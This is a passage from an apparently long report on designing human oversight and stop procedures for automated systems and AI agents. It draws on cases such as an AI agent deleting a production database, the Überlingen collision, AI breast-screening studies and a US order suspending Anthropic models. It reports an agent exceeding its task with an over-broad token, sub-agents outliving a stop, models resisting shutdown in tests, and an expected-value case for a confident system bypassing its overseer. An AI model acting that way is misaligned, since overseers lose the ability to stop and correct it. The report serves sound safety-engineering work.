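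Railway recovered the deleted data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing the recovery and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the provider keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. The data was therefore recoverable from the start, but for at least 30 hours nobody could give the customer a recovery time. The deleted state counts as reversible if the limit is one week, but not if it is 24 hours, which a car-rental desk would surely want.

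Restoring the database could not undo what other people and systems had done while it was missing. Renters had already travelled to the counter and could not get back the time they lost that Saturday. The payment company Stripe went on billing newer customers whose accounts did not exist in the three-month-old copy, and Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks. The later, full recovery would have brought those accounts back, but even a perfect copy returns a database only to the moment before the deletion, so staff still have to merge the bookings they took by hand after that.

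Whether a deletion could be undone depended on how it was made. According to Abdelwahab, customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the call that the agent used took effect immediately. A list with a single entry marking volume deletion as reversible would therefore have been wrong about the agent's call.

Whether deleted data can be recovered also depends on the layer at which it was deleted. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had erased data inside a running database asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received. A reply called the cases very different, because the agent at PocketOS had deleted the whole volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot for volume deletions.

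Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to every deletion and also delayed the deletion of backups. This added a reversible state to the state diagram, between the delete command and the loss of the data. The window helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, and a window that opens on Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon, which may be before anyone is back at work.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token, and both had a stake in how others saw the incident. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the set-up process had not made the choice obvious. On either account, this token could do far more than its job required, and PocketOS did not know that. A list of states drawn up from the agent's assigned task would not have included the deletion of the live database.

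The surest way to test an entry in the list is to perform the reversal. Someone puts a test copy into the bad state by the same route the agent would use, and the named person restores it while a colleague records the time and cost. If PocketOS had deleted a test volume through the API and tried to restore it, the company would probably have discovered the missing backups in an afternoon.

### Safe states other than "off"

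IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

The right category depends on what the power is doing. If a motor brakes a heavy rotating drum, category 1 is better, because cutting the power at once lets the drum coast. A robot that grips a part by motor force may need category 2, because it would drop the part without power. But a machine that stays powered can start moving again unexpectedly, so an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Similarly, Perez describes an escalator "glide stop", used in Washington for ordinary stops, that brings the steps gently to a halt within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), whereas the emergency stop acts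 immediately.

A chemical plant needs its ordered shutdown because an abrupt stop can cause the release that the operators want to prevent. As Perez explains, plants also have a safety instrumented system, whose sensors, logic and shutdown valves bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards that state. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection if the automatic shutdown fails.

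A safety system can contribute to harm. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. A list of the actions a system can take should therefore include changes to its own safety functions.

A stationary train may be safe but still endanger or obstruct others. Perez points out that a passenger's alarm has to reach the driver, the driver's response has to fit with the signalling, and controllers have to account for the trains behind. Where the train stops also matters, because if there is smoke on board in a tunnel, running on to the next station may be safer than stopping at once. The safe state for a train could therefore be written as "stationary where passengers can leave, with following trains held at signals".

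For automated road vehicles, the usual term for a safe state is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. A car is much safer stopped on the hard shoulder of a motorway than in the fast lane, but to reach the shoulder it needs steering, brakes and enough sensing to change lanes, and one of these may have just failed. A specification should therefore name a safe state for each type of fault and the parts that must keep working until the vehicle reaches it.

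The payments company faces a milder version of this problem. Shutting down the whole payments system would stop the duplicate invoices but might also stop salaries. In a better safe state, supplier transfers are on hold, payroll continues, new invoices wait in a queue and the agent's records remain intact.

### Interventions that leave the system running

Many problems don't require stopping the system. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervention" for a temporary change in what an automated process does, after which the process resumes. His taxonomy has six levels, ordered by the mental effort they require, and covers continuous control and decisions on single cases.

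Herrmann also sets general requirements. The automated system stays active in the background, the interface shows who has control and when the intervention ends, and nobody has to remember the earlier settings. People can reverse the effects if necessary, and a log records what they did. Applied level by level, these requirements suggest the entries in the last column:

| Level | Continuous control | Single decisions | What to preserve |
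|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause and resume | A self-parking car waits while children pass | A warehouse delays an order until a storm is over | The point reached, and the condition for resuming |
| 2. Take over | The driver steers past a construction site | A user corrects an order in an emergency | Current information, and a clear sign of who has control |
| 3. Change data, a threshold or a rule for a time | The car drives more slowly through scenic country | Certain goods lose their priority in delivery | The old value and its return date |
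| 4. Experiment | A user raises an alarm threshold to see whether false alarms stop | A route planner avoids a road to see whether deliveries speed up | A baseline for comparison, and a way to end the trial at once |
| 5. Change a future period | A garden gets less water for several days | Some types of order wait until a supplier updates its warranties | The start and end dates, visible to other users |
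| 6. Change several linked processes | A house delays its energy-hungry appliances until the sun returns | An order waits for a court ruling although other deliveries depend on it | The earlier settings of each process, and a list of what depends on what |

Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off their emergency brake assistant because it brakes when cars merge closely in front of them. Some forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a set time and then signalled when it was active again would remove that risk. People also tend to avoid an emergency stop when restarting is slow and expensive, so they let a process continue even when they doubt it. If the owner's only specified option is a full shutdown, the owner will probably use it late.

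Automatic resumption suits a temporary condition, such as children behind a car, but it can be dangerous after a fault. If the engineer suspends transfers because the agent is duplicating invoices, a timer that restarts the agent after half an hour also restarts the duplication. A suspension for a fault should last until someone authorized to restart the system ends it.

There is little evidence yet for the taxonomy as a whole. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, without experiments, and found no complete interface of this kind in use. Only single functions exist, such as the party mode on a heating system. The levels are still a useful checklist for the "permitted action" field, because whoever writes the specification can use them to check whether the owner can do anything between watching and shutting down.

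### What outlives the stop of an AI agent

Perez distinguishes the model in an AI agent from the programs around it. The model only produces output, such as a request to send an email, and a program with access to the email account carries out the request. A person can therefore stop the actions by ordinary means, whatever the model writes. But an agent usually has several such programs, and stopping the one on the screen may leave others running.

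Some actions will be unfinished when the stop arrives. If the agent has sent a payment request and received no answer, nobody knows whether the payment went through. Sending it again may pay the supplier twice, while ignoring it may leave a payment unrecorded. The owner should mark the request as unresolved and ask the bank. To stop cleanly, the system must also close the agent's scheduled jobs and sent instructions one by one, which is possible only if software outside the agent has kept a register of them.

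An agent may also have started sub-agents to carry out parts of the task, and these may have started others. Depending on the software, sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. The owner needs a list of running agents from the hosting platform, because the agent's own list may be incomplete or wrong. The owner also needs a command that stops the agent and all its sub-agents at once.

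Credentials can outlive both. An access token works for whoever holds it until it expires or somebody revokes it, so ending the agent's session does not disable a copy left in a file or in a sub-agent's memory. The PocketOS token was long-lived. Abdelwahab says Railway's newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens and lets the customer choose which projects they cover. If a token expires after 15 minutes and nobody can renew it, a forgotten copy can be used for 15 minutes at most.

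The order of these steps depends on the fault. If an agent is deleting data or may be under an attacker's control, the owner should revoke its credentials first and accept some half-finished work. If the agent has made a harmless mistake halfway through a transfer, it is better to let the program complete or reverse the transfer before revoking access. The owner also needs a separate login for repairs, because revoking the agent's access may otherwise lock out the person who has to cancel the duplicates.

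For the payments agent, the safe state could then read: "No agent or sub-agent is running. No agent credential works. No supplier transfer can leave the queue. Every unanswered request is listed with the name of the person who will check it."

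## Deciding in advance who prevails in a disagreement

Suppose the duty engineer suspends supplier transfers at 16:50, and two minutes later the sales director calls because a supplier will cancel a delivery unless it is paid today. If the company has not decided in advance who prevails, the more senior or more persistent person probably will. A disagreement procedure has to cover conflicts between an overseer and the system, between two overseers, and between an overseer and a superior or an outside authority. Most procedures use one of four rules: one objection stops the system, both overseers must agree to stop it, a third person arbitrates, or the system's advice prevails.

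Some disagreements end as soon as both sides have the same information. *What the heck is it doing?*, a paper by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais on conflicts between operators and automated aircraft, gives the example of two agents who both want to fly at 5,000 feet. One believes the aircraft is at 6,000 feet and the other believes it is at 4,000, so they steer in opposite directions. A reliable altimeter resolves this conflict, but not one in which one agent wants to climb and the other wants to descend. The sales director may withdraw the objection on hearing about the duplicate invoices. If the director has seen the alarm and still wants the supplier paid, the company needs a rule for who prevails.

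### How often each rule errs

Suppose two overseers each miss 20% of real problems and wrongly stop 2% of sound runs, and their errors are independent. If either may stop the system, a problem gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. A sound run continues only if neither stops it, so the pair wrongly stops 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% of sound runs.

Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of problems and wrongly object to 2% of sound runs, and their errors are independent. If both must agree to stop a run, 1 − 0.8² = 36% of problems get through, and they wrongly stop 0.02² = 0.04% of sound runs.

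A third person with the same error rates can act as arbiter, deciding only when the two overseers disagree. They disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of real problems, and the arbiter misses a fifth of those. Both overseers miss another 4%, so this procedure misses 10.4% of real problems in total. By the same calculation, it misjudges 0.12% of sound runs.

| Rule | Real problems missed | Sound runs wrongly stopped |
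|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 20% | 2% |
| Either of two may stop | 4% | 3.96% |
| Both must agree to stop | 36% | 0.04% |
| A third person decides splits | 10.4% | 0.12% |

The wording of a rule affects who prevails in a disagreement. If two people must agree before a system acts, as in the EU rule on verification by two people, either of them can stop it from acting.

The cheapest rule depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose one run in 100 has a real problem and every stop costs the same, whether or not it was needed. Ignoring the arbiter's pay and the delay, arbitration is cheapest when a missed problem costs between about 1.3 and 60 times as much as a stop. Above that range, letting either overseer stop the system is cheaper, and below it, requiring both to agree to a stop is cheaper. The arbiter would hear about 42 cases in every 1,000 runs, 39 of them false alarms.

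Shared errors weaken all these results. Suppose the two overseers use the same dashboard, and it hides half of the problems each misses. Ten per cent of problems are then invisible to both, and letting either one stop the system leaves 11.1% of problems undetected instead of 4%. An arbiter with the same dashboard would raise the arbitration figure from 10.4% to 13.1%. If the overseers' errors coincided completely, every rule would give 20% and 2%, and the second overseer would add nothing. Giving the overseers different sources of information helps, as does having each write down a judgement before seeing the other's.

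### When stopping should be the default

Let *p* be the probability that a problem is real, *L* the loss that a stop can still prevent, and *C* the cost of the stop. Continuing costs *p* × *L* on average, while stopping costs *C*. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

If a suspension costs the payments company €400 and a batch of duplicate payments would cost it €20,000, the company should stop whenever the probability of a real problem exceeds 2%.

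If one run in 100 is faulty, the overseers' error rates imply that they split over a real problem in 0.01 × 0.32 = 0.32% of all runs and over a false alarm in 0.99 × 0.0392 = 3.88%. The probability that a problem is real when exactly one overseer objects is therefore 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 3.88), or about 7.6%. That is well above 2%, so the company should stop. The objector will still be wrong more than nine times in ten, so an overseer may cause many needless stops while doing the job correctly.

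The answer can change with the base rate. If only one run in 1,000 has a real problem, the probability of a real problem after a split is about 0.8%, and the company should let the transfers continue unless it has other evidence.

The formula cannot settle a disagreement about its inputs. The sales director may put the cost of a lost supplier at €50,000, and an engineer may not know whether that is right. Someone should estimate *L* and *C* when nothing is urgent, with the people who would bear each of them, and write down the resulting rule so that the overseer on duty only has to recognise the case.

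### When the machine's advice prevails

Two aircraft on a collision course cannot pause while people confer, so a right to stop would not help, and one instruction has to prevail. Large aircraft carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, about 35 seconds before the closest approach. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

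On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a review by the US aviation regulator, reconstructs the final minute:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing, whose crew obeys |
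| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio while the controller is busy at another screen |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS in the Tupolev issues "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot repeated the objection five seconds before the collision.

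Investigators concluded that both crews had followed the procedures they were trained in. The Tupolev's operations manual treated controllers' instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing operator's manual followed clear US guidance to obey the advisory. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller came first.

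Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, wanted a TCAS advisory to prevail. TCAS issues one only when other means of keeping aircraft apart have failed, and by then there may be too little time to consult anyone. In its report, quoted by FlightGlobal, the bureau adds that the system's design only allows crews to follow an advisory. A crew that does something else also defeats the coordination with the other aircraft.

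US rules already gave TCAS priority, according to the American pilot Albright, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not address the question. Two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board had nearly collided in similar circumstances in January 2001. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003 so that a TCAS advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

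The accident also exposed a gap in the rules for people who cannot reach whoever has authority. A controller in Karlsruhe saw a conflict alert on his display and tried three times to phone Zurich, but the telephones were down for maintenance. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but regulations required him to coordinate with the responsible controller first. A specification should state what a person may do in that situation.

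TCAS has priority because its question is narrow, its method is tested, and there is no time for discussion. A payments agent's assurance that its invoices are correct meets none of these conditions. An independent program that blocks any invoice number already paid comes closer to meeting them, so the company could reasonably forbid an engineer to override it alone.

### Whether a system has reason to accept a stop

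*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple mathematical model of the opposite case, in which a system should give way to a person. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The person knows whether the action is good, but the robot is unsure.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always allows good actions and blocks bad ones, asking the person first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A robot trying to do what the person values therefore does better by letting the person switch it off.

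The advantage depends on how uncertain the robot is and how reliable the person is. Unlike the perfect judge, the overseer from the earlier calculation misses 20% of bad actions and blocks 2% of good ones. With this overseer, if *q* is the robot's probability that the action is good, acting at once has an expected value of 20*q* − 10 and asking has an expected value of 11.8*q* − 2. Acting has the higher expected value once *q* exceeds about 97.6%, so a system that confident has a reason to bypass the overseer, even if its confidence is mistaken.

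Orseau and Armstrong studied a different problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). A system that learns from rewards may also learn from its interruptions. In one example, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors, but people bring it in whenever it rains. The robot may learn to stay indoors because the interruptions reduce its reward for working outside. A safely interruptible agent learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it, so it does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some standard learning methods already have this property and that others need a modification.

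Both results depend on assumptions about what a system values or how it learns, and a company buying an AI agent usually cannot check those assumptions. Some models have also resisted shutdown in tests, so the stop control has to stay outside the agent, even if the agent seems cooperative.

### Arbitration between human and AI readers

Breast screening in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has long used two readers for each mammogram, who each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The rule for settling the result varied among the five services that Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Three sent only split decisions to arbitration, while two sent every case that either reader wanted to recall.

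Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens if an AI program replaces the second reader. They took past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the disputed cases. Their decisions did not affect the women's care. The results show the same trade-off as the calculation for two overseers:

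| | Two human readers | One human and one AI reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught if either may recall | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers caught after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer recalled if either may recall | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Women without cancer recalled after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The share of cancers caught looks low because the count includes cancers discovered up to 39 months later, many of which human readers could not have found at the time.

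Before arbitration, the human and AI pair caught almost ten percentage points more of the cancers than the two human readers did. Arbitration removed most of that advantage. The arbitrators overruled the program in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. The original screening had found only 13 of these cancers, and the other 80 appeared later. But the arbitrators also rightly overruled the program in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had recalled a woman without cancer. Always letting the program prevail would have caught the 93 cancers but added 2,307 unnecessary recalls.

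The arbitrators often had good reason to doubt the program. Experts had marked the true location of 84 of the overruled cancers, and in 36 of these the program had marked the wrong place. It also did not use earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could compare with the new ones. In 24 cases, though, it had marked only the cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest that clearer explanations, confidence values and fewer false marks might help arbitrators recognise such cases.

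Replacing a reader also increased the arbitrators' workload. At the centre that arbitrated only splits, the arbitration rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4% of cases. At the centre that arbitrated every recall, it rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. Total reading time still fell by an estimated 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. An organisation that adds an AI overseer should expect more disputes and staff arbitration accordingly. Both studies tested a Google system and had Google employees among their authors, so independent replication would be valuable.

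In a smaller French study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers and made the final decision, with no arbiter. They saw the first reader's marks on mammograms from 220 women. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as an equally wrong one from a colleague. They corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew whether it was a person or a program, compared with 13.6% when they did not. But they also dismissed 13 correct AI findings, and their final decisions were less accurate after an AI first reading than after a human one (80.8% against 85.0%), because the program raised more false alarms. Telling an overseer whether an opinion came from a person or a program seems useful, but it can't make up for a badly set alarm threshold.

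### Orders from a superior or a government

When a superior and an overseer disagree, the safest general rule is that the superior may order a stop at any time but may not act alone to cancel the overseer's stop. In the payments example, losing a supplier would hurt the sales director, while duplicate payments would come out of somebody else's budget. The finance director answers for both losses and should therefore make the ruling. If the finance director is also the overseer's line manager, the specification should protect the overseer from punishment for a reasonable stop that turned out to be unnecessary.

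Disagreements with outside authorities are harder to plan for, because an organisation cannot write the authority's side of the procedure. The US order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, left authority, evidence and standing in dispute.

The order followed an informal demand. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, cites an Axios report based on an unnamed source. It said that officials contacted the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models. According to the source, the government had already tested Fable and approved its release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. The formal directive arrived at 5:21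 p.m., and Anthropic obeyed it.

Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent and fair statutory process. Perez points out that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. An executive order from the previous week did not specify who could halt a deployed model.

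The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to Amazon researchers who got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the order by arguing that national security mattered more than revenue. In the inequality *p* × *L* > *C*, her argument concerned the size of the possible loss (*L*), while Anthropic argued mainly that this bypass added little risk (*p*) and that a recall would cost a lot (*C*).

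Amazon's researchers, Anthropic's engineers and the Commerce Department's testing centre all had relevant knowledge, but no rule determined whose assessment counted. The industry also had no agreed scale for the severity of a bypass. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Such a scale could supply a trigger, but it would not determine who prevails when two parties score the same bypass differently. Most of the detailed evidence in this dispute comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in the outcome.

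An organisation can prepare for such an order by naming a person who receives official orders at any hour, checks that they are genuine and knows which lawyer to call. That person should be able to carry out a lawful stop order before the organisation contests it. The organisation should also be able to stop service for some users without stopping it for all, which Anthropic could not do.

### While the dispute is open

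Arbitration takes time, so the procedure must specify what the system does in the meantime. This choice should weigh the loss that could occur before the ruling against the loss from pausing for the same length of time. If the finance director needs two hours to rule and the bank collects in ten minutes, the entire batch could be lost, while a pause may cost only a late fee, so the transfers should stay suspended. Where a pause is itself dangerous, the system must keep operating in a limited way, such as an aircraft following its advisory or a hospital device continuing on its last safe setting.

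Silence needs its own entry for each person who might fail to answer:

- If the owner does not respond to an alarm, the system moves to its safe state by itself when *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is now the share of such alarms that prove real.
- If a second approver does not respond, the action does not go ahead.
- If the arbiter does not respond by a stated time, the interim state continues and the decision passes to a named deputy.

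Without a deputy, an arbiter could keep the system stopped indefinitely by not answering the phone. Restarting the system automatically when the deadline passes would instead let anyone who could delay the ruling force a restart.

The record of dissent should state who objected, when, what they had seen, what they expected to happen, who overruled them and why. Both sides should write entries of similar length, so that objecting takes no more paperwork than agreeing. Someone should later add what actually happened. Warren and colleagues could count cancers whose detection had been wrongly overruled only because they had the women's medical outcomes for more than three years afterwards. Over time, these records let a company replace the assumed 20% and 2% with its own error rates. They also protect people like the Tupolev's copilot, whose objection investigators learned of only from the cockpit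 voice recorder.

### Who may lift a stop

The person who lifts a stop needs evidence about the fault that caused it. For the payments agent, the finance director might require that an engineer has found the cause, that the agent has processed the faulty invoices correctly in a test, and that somebody has resolved every unanswered bank request. A second engineer should check these results, because whoever repaired the agent will tend to believe the repair worked. If nobody can find the cause, the director may still allow a restart limited to small payments, each approved by a person.

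Anthropic's models also returned in stages. On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to go back to a limited group, which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 followed on 1 July. Its new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests than before. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

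The standard for lifting the order was much less clear. When the first models returned, Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which steps had satisfied the government. If the testers considered even the old safeguards strong, it is hard to tell whether the government was persuaded by the classifier, the promises of closer cooperation or something else. A company can at least ask for the conditions for lifting an order in writing on the day it receives one.

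Lifting a stop can also start a new disagreement. Pizziol and colleagues describe an unmanned helicopter flying towards its first waypoint in July 2011 when it began to rain. A safety pilot, who had a standing right to take over, switched to manual control and happened to fly over the waypoint while trying to land. The software registered the waypoint as reached and moved on to the next phase, but the ground crew's display did not change. When the rain stopped and the pilot handed back control, the helicopter headed for the second waypoint. The crew, who had expected it to resume the first leg, began to panic. Pizziol and colleagues propose either making such changes a shared decision or informing the other side, although a person may miss or misread the message. For the payments agent, the engineer could read the next planned action aloud from the queue and compare it with the agent's own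 list before anyone releases a transfer.

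## Setting the reach-time target

A company has to base its reach-time target on how soon a fault in the process causes damage that nobody can reverse, rather than on how quickly its duty engineers usually respond. For example, if a bank will collect duplicate payments 20 minutes after the alarm, a 30-minute target is too long to prevent this.

### The reach-time budget

The calculation starts with the time between the beginning of the problem (t₀) and the moment the system leaves its last reversible state (t₃). Reliability analysts in the US nuclear industry call this the system time window. Nobody can respond before the trigger appears, so the analyst subtracts the detection delay, and then a margin for whatever goes wrong during the response:

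- time available = (t₃ − t₀) − detection delay
- reach-time target = time available − required margin

In the payments example, the window from 15:50 to 17:00 is 70 minutes. The alarm takes 50 of them, which leaves 20. Subtracting the required 10-minute margin gives a reach-time target of 10 minutes.

The next step is to find out whether anyone can meet that target. Reach time is the sum of seven parts:

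reach time = notify + reach the owner + understand + decide + resolve any dispute + act + take effect

For the payments desk, with invented figures, the budget might look like this:

| Part | Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0.5 | The alarm system places a call |
| Reach the owner | 4.5 | The first contact answers and gets to a computer |
| Understand | 2 | The engineer compares the invoice numbers |
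| Decide | 0.5 | The written rule leaves little to consider |
| Resolve any dispute | 0 | The suspension stands while the finance director rules |
| Act | 1 | The engineer logs in and suspends transfers |
| Take effect | 1.5 | The queue stops releasing transfers |
| **Total** | **10** | |

The zero assumes that the disagreement procedure lets the engineer suspend transfers without first getting the sales director's consent. If the engineer needed that consent and getting it took 12 minutes, the reach time would be 22 minutes and the money would be gone. Listing the parts of the reach time separately also shows which improvements would help. Here, having an engineer already at the desk would save more than four minutes, but a faster computer would save almost no time.

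The margin is needed even on an ordinary day. A suspension by the second contact, 15 minutes after the alarm, misses the target but still comes five minutes before the bank acts.

A single calculation can be misleading when the deadline is a time of day. If the duplicates start at 16:30 instead of 15:50, the window shrinks to 30 minutes. An alarm that takes 50 minutes then sounds at 17:20, after the bank has collected, when even an immediate response is too late. The analyst therefore has to use the worst starting time the process allows, which for this company makes the target impossible to meet unless the process changes.

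### How US nuclear plants allow for delay

The fullest published method for this kind of calculation comes from nuclear power. US plants must be able to shut down safely after a fire. They normally ensure this by separating the main shutdown equipment from its backup with a fire barrier or sufficient distance. Some plants wanted to rely instead on staff leaving the control room to open valves, pull fuses or start pumps by hand. These plants needed an exemption from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its reviewers needed a way to judge whether the staff would be quick enough.

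Their guide, published in 2007 under the number NUREG-1852, is the NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*. Its timeline has four marks:

```
          T0              T1                T2             T3
fire      fire            diagnosis         action         too
starts    detected        complete          complete       late
|---------|---------------|-----------------|--------------|
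undetected   diagnosis      implementation     time margin
```

T0 is when the trigger occurs, T2 is when the safe state is reached, and T3 is when the last reversible state is lost. The plant has to show that T2 plus the margin is no later than T3.

Diagnosis ends when the crew has confirmed the fire, located it and decided what to do. During implementation, somebody has to find the right procedure, call the local operator, collect a radio, keys and perhaps breathing apparatus, walk to the valve, turn it and check that this had the intended effect. An estimate that covers only turning the valve would leave out most of the delay.

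In later guidance on estimating human error during fires, the NRC tells analysts to set an action's probability of failure to 1 if diagnosis and execution together take longer than the time available, however good the crew is. The same applies if the plant has too few people for the job or if nobody can reach the place where it must be done.

People need to meet the reach-time target reliably, not just once. The NRC calls an action feasible if people can complete it within the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

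The time available and the time required are both uncertain. The time available depends on whether the fire spreads quickly or smoulders, how sensitive the detectors are, how air moves through the room and what is stored there that week. The time required depends on locked doors, stiff handwheels, faulty radios, water on the floor, fire hoses across the corridor and how well a particular person copes with a mask. Some of these problems are hard to include in a drill, and staff may not be allowed to turn the valve while the plant is running at full power.

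A plant can allow for this uncertainty by making pessimistic estimates, for example by assuming that the fire destroys everything in the room at once and that the detectors respond late. Or it can make realistic estimates and add time for each source of delay that the drill left out.

Sometimes the crew must respond to a second fault, such as a valve that closes by itself because the fire has damaged a cable. That can happen at any point in the fire, so the analyst has to assume it happens when the crew would have the least time to respond. If one person must do two jobs in different buildings, or one job can't begin until another ends, the timeline has to show the jobs in sequence, and each may need its own deadline and margin.

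### How large a margin

The NRC once considered setting a fixed margin for all fire-related actions. It searched for data on how much longer people take in a real fire than in a drill, found nothing it could use directly, and brought together six experts in April and May 2004 to estimate the difference. Their estimates suggested that a factor of two would reasonably cover the uncertainties. With that margin, a plant whose crew takes 15 minutes in a demonstration should still be safe if the real action takes 30.

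The NRC later dropped the planned rule and kept the factor of two only to illustrate how to think about margins. It warns analysts not to treat the factor as a requirement. The evidence for the factor is expert judgement about one kind of emergency.

The factor applies to a demonstrated time, not an estimated one. The panel heard of extreme cases in which people estimated that a complex action would take 30 minutes and a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90. Doubling the estimate would have given only 60 minutes. A company that has never tested its own stop procedure therefore has no sound basis for a margin, whatever factor it chooses.

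With a factor of two, the reach-time target is half the time available. The payments desk's 10-minute target meets this standard exactly, provided that the figure is based on drills, including some at inconvenient hours. If the figure was only agreed in a meeting, the company has calculated its target correctly but doesn't know whether its staff can meet it.

### The industry's objection

Plant operators complained that the NRC's criteria were very hard to apply, and the NRC published their comments with its replies. An association of companies that own boiling-water reactors argued that their fire analyses already assumed unusually bad fires. It said the new criteria added further pessimistic assumptions about how people would respond, including a demand to identify all possible delays. It also argued that the extra work was out of proportion to the risk it would remove.

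Cautious assumptions that are each defensible may together lead a plant to abandon a useful safeguard. Suppose a realistic analysis gives a crew 60 minutes for a job that takes 25, leaving 35 minutes to spare. If one analyst cautiously cuts the time available to 40 minutes and another doubles the time required to 50, the crew would appear to be 10 minutes short.

The NRC replied that the uncertainties were real and that people are typically less reliable than the fire barriers they would replace. A plant that found the criteria too demanding could build the barriers instead. The NRC also said the criteria were flexible because the industry had objected to a single fixed margin. A plant with a very pessimistic estimate of the time available, or an unusually realistic drill, could justify adding little or no margin.

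The NRC's answer argues persuasively for allowing for uncertainty, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever prepares the analysis, who may be under pressure to show that the existing arrangement passes. The simplest protection is to use realistic figures throughout and put all the caution into one visible margin, so that a reviewer can see how large it is and argue about that number alone.

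The amount of analysis can also vary with the time available. The NRC expects a simple justification when a straightforward action has several hours to spare, and a rigorous one when the crew has a few tens of minutes at most. It acknowledges that a pass-or-fail test of this kind may not settle some cases where time is very short.

### When a designer may rely on a person

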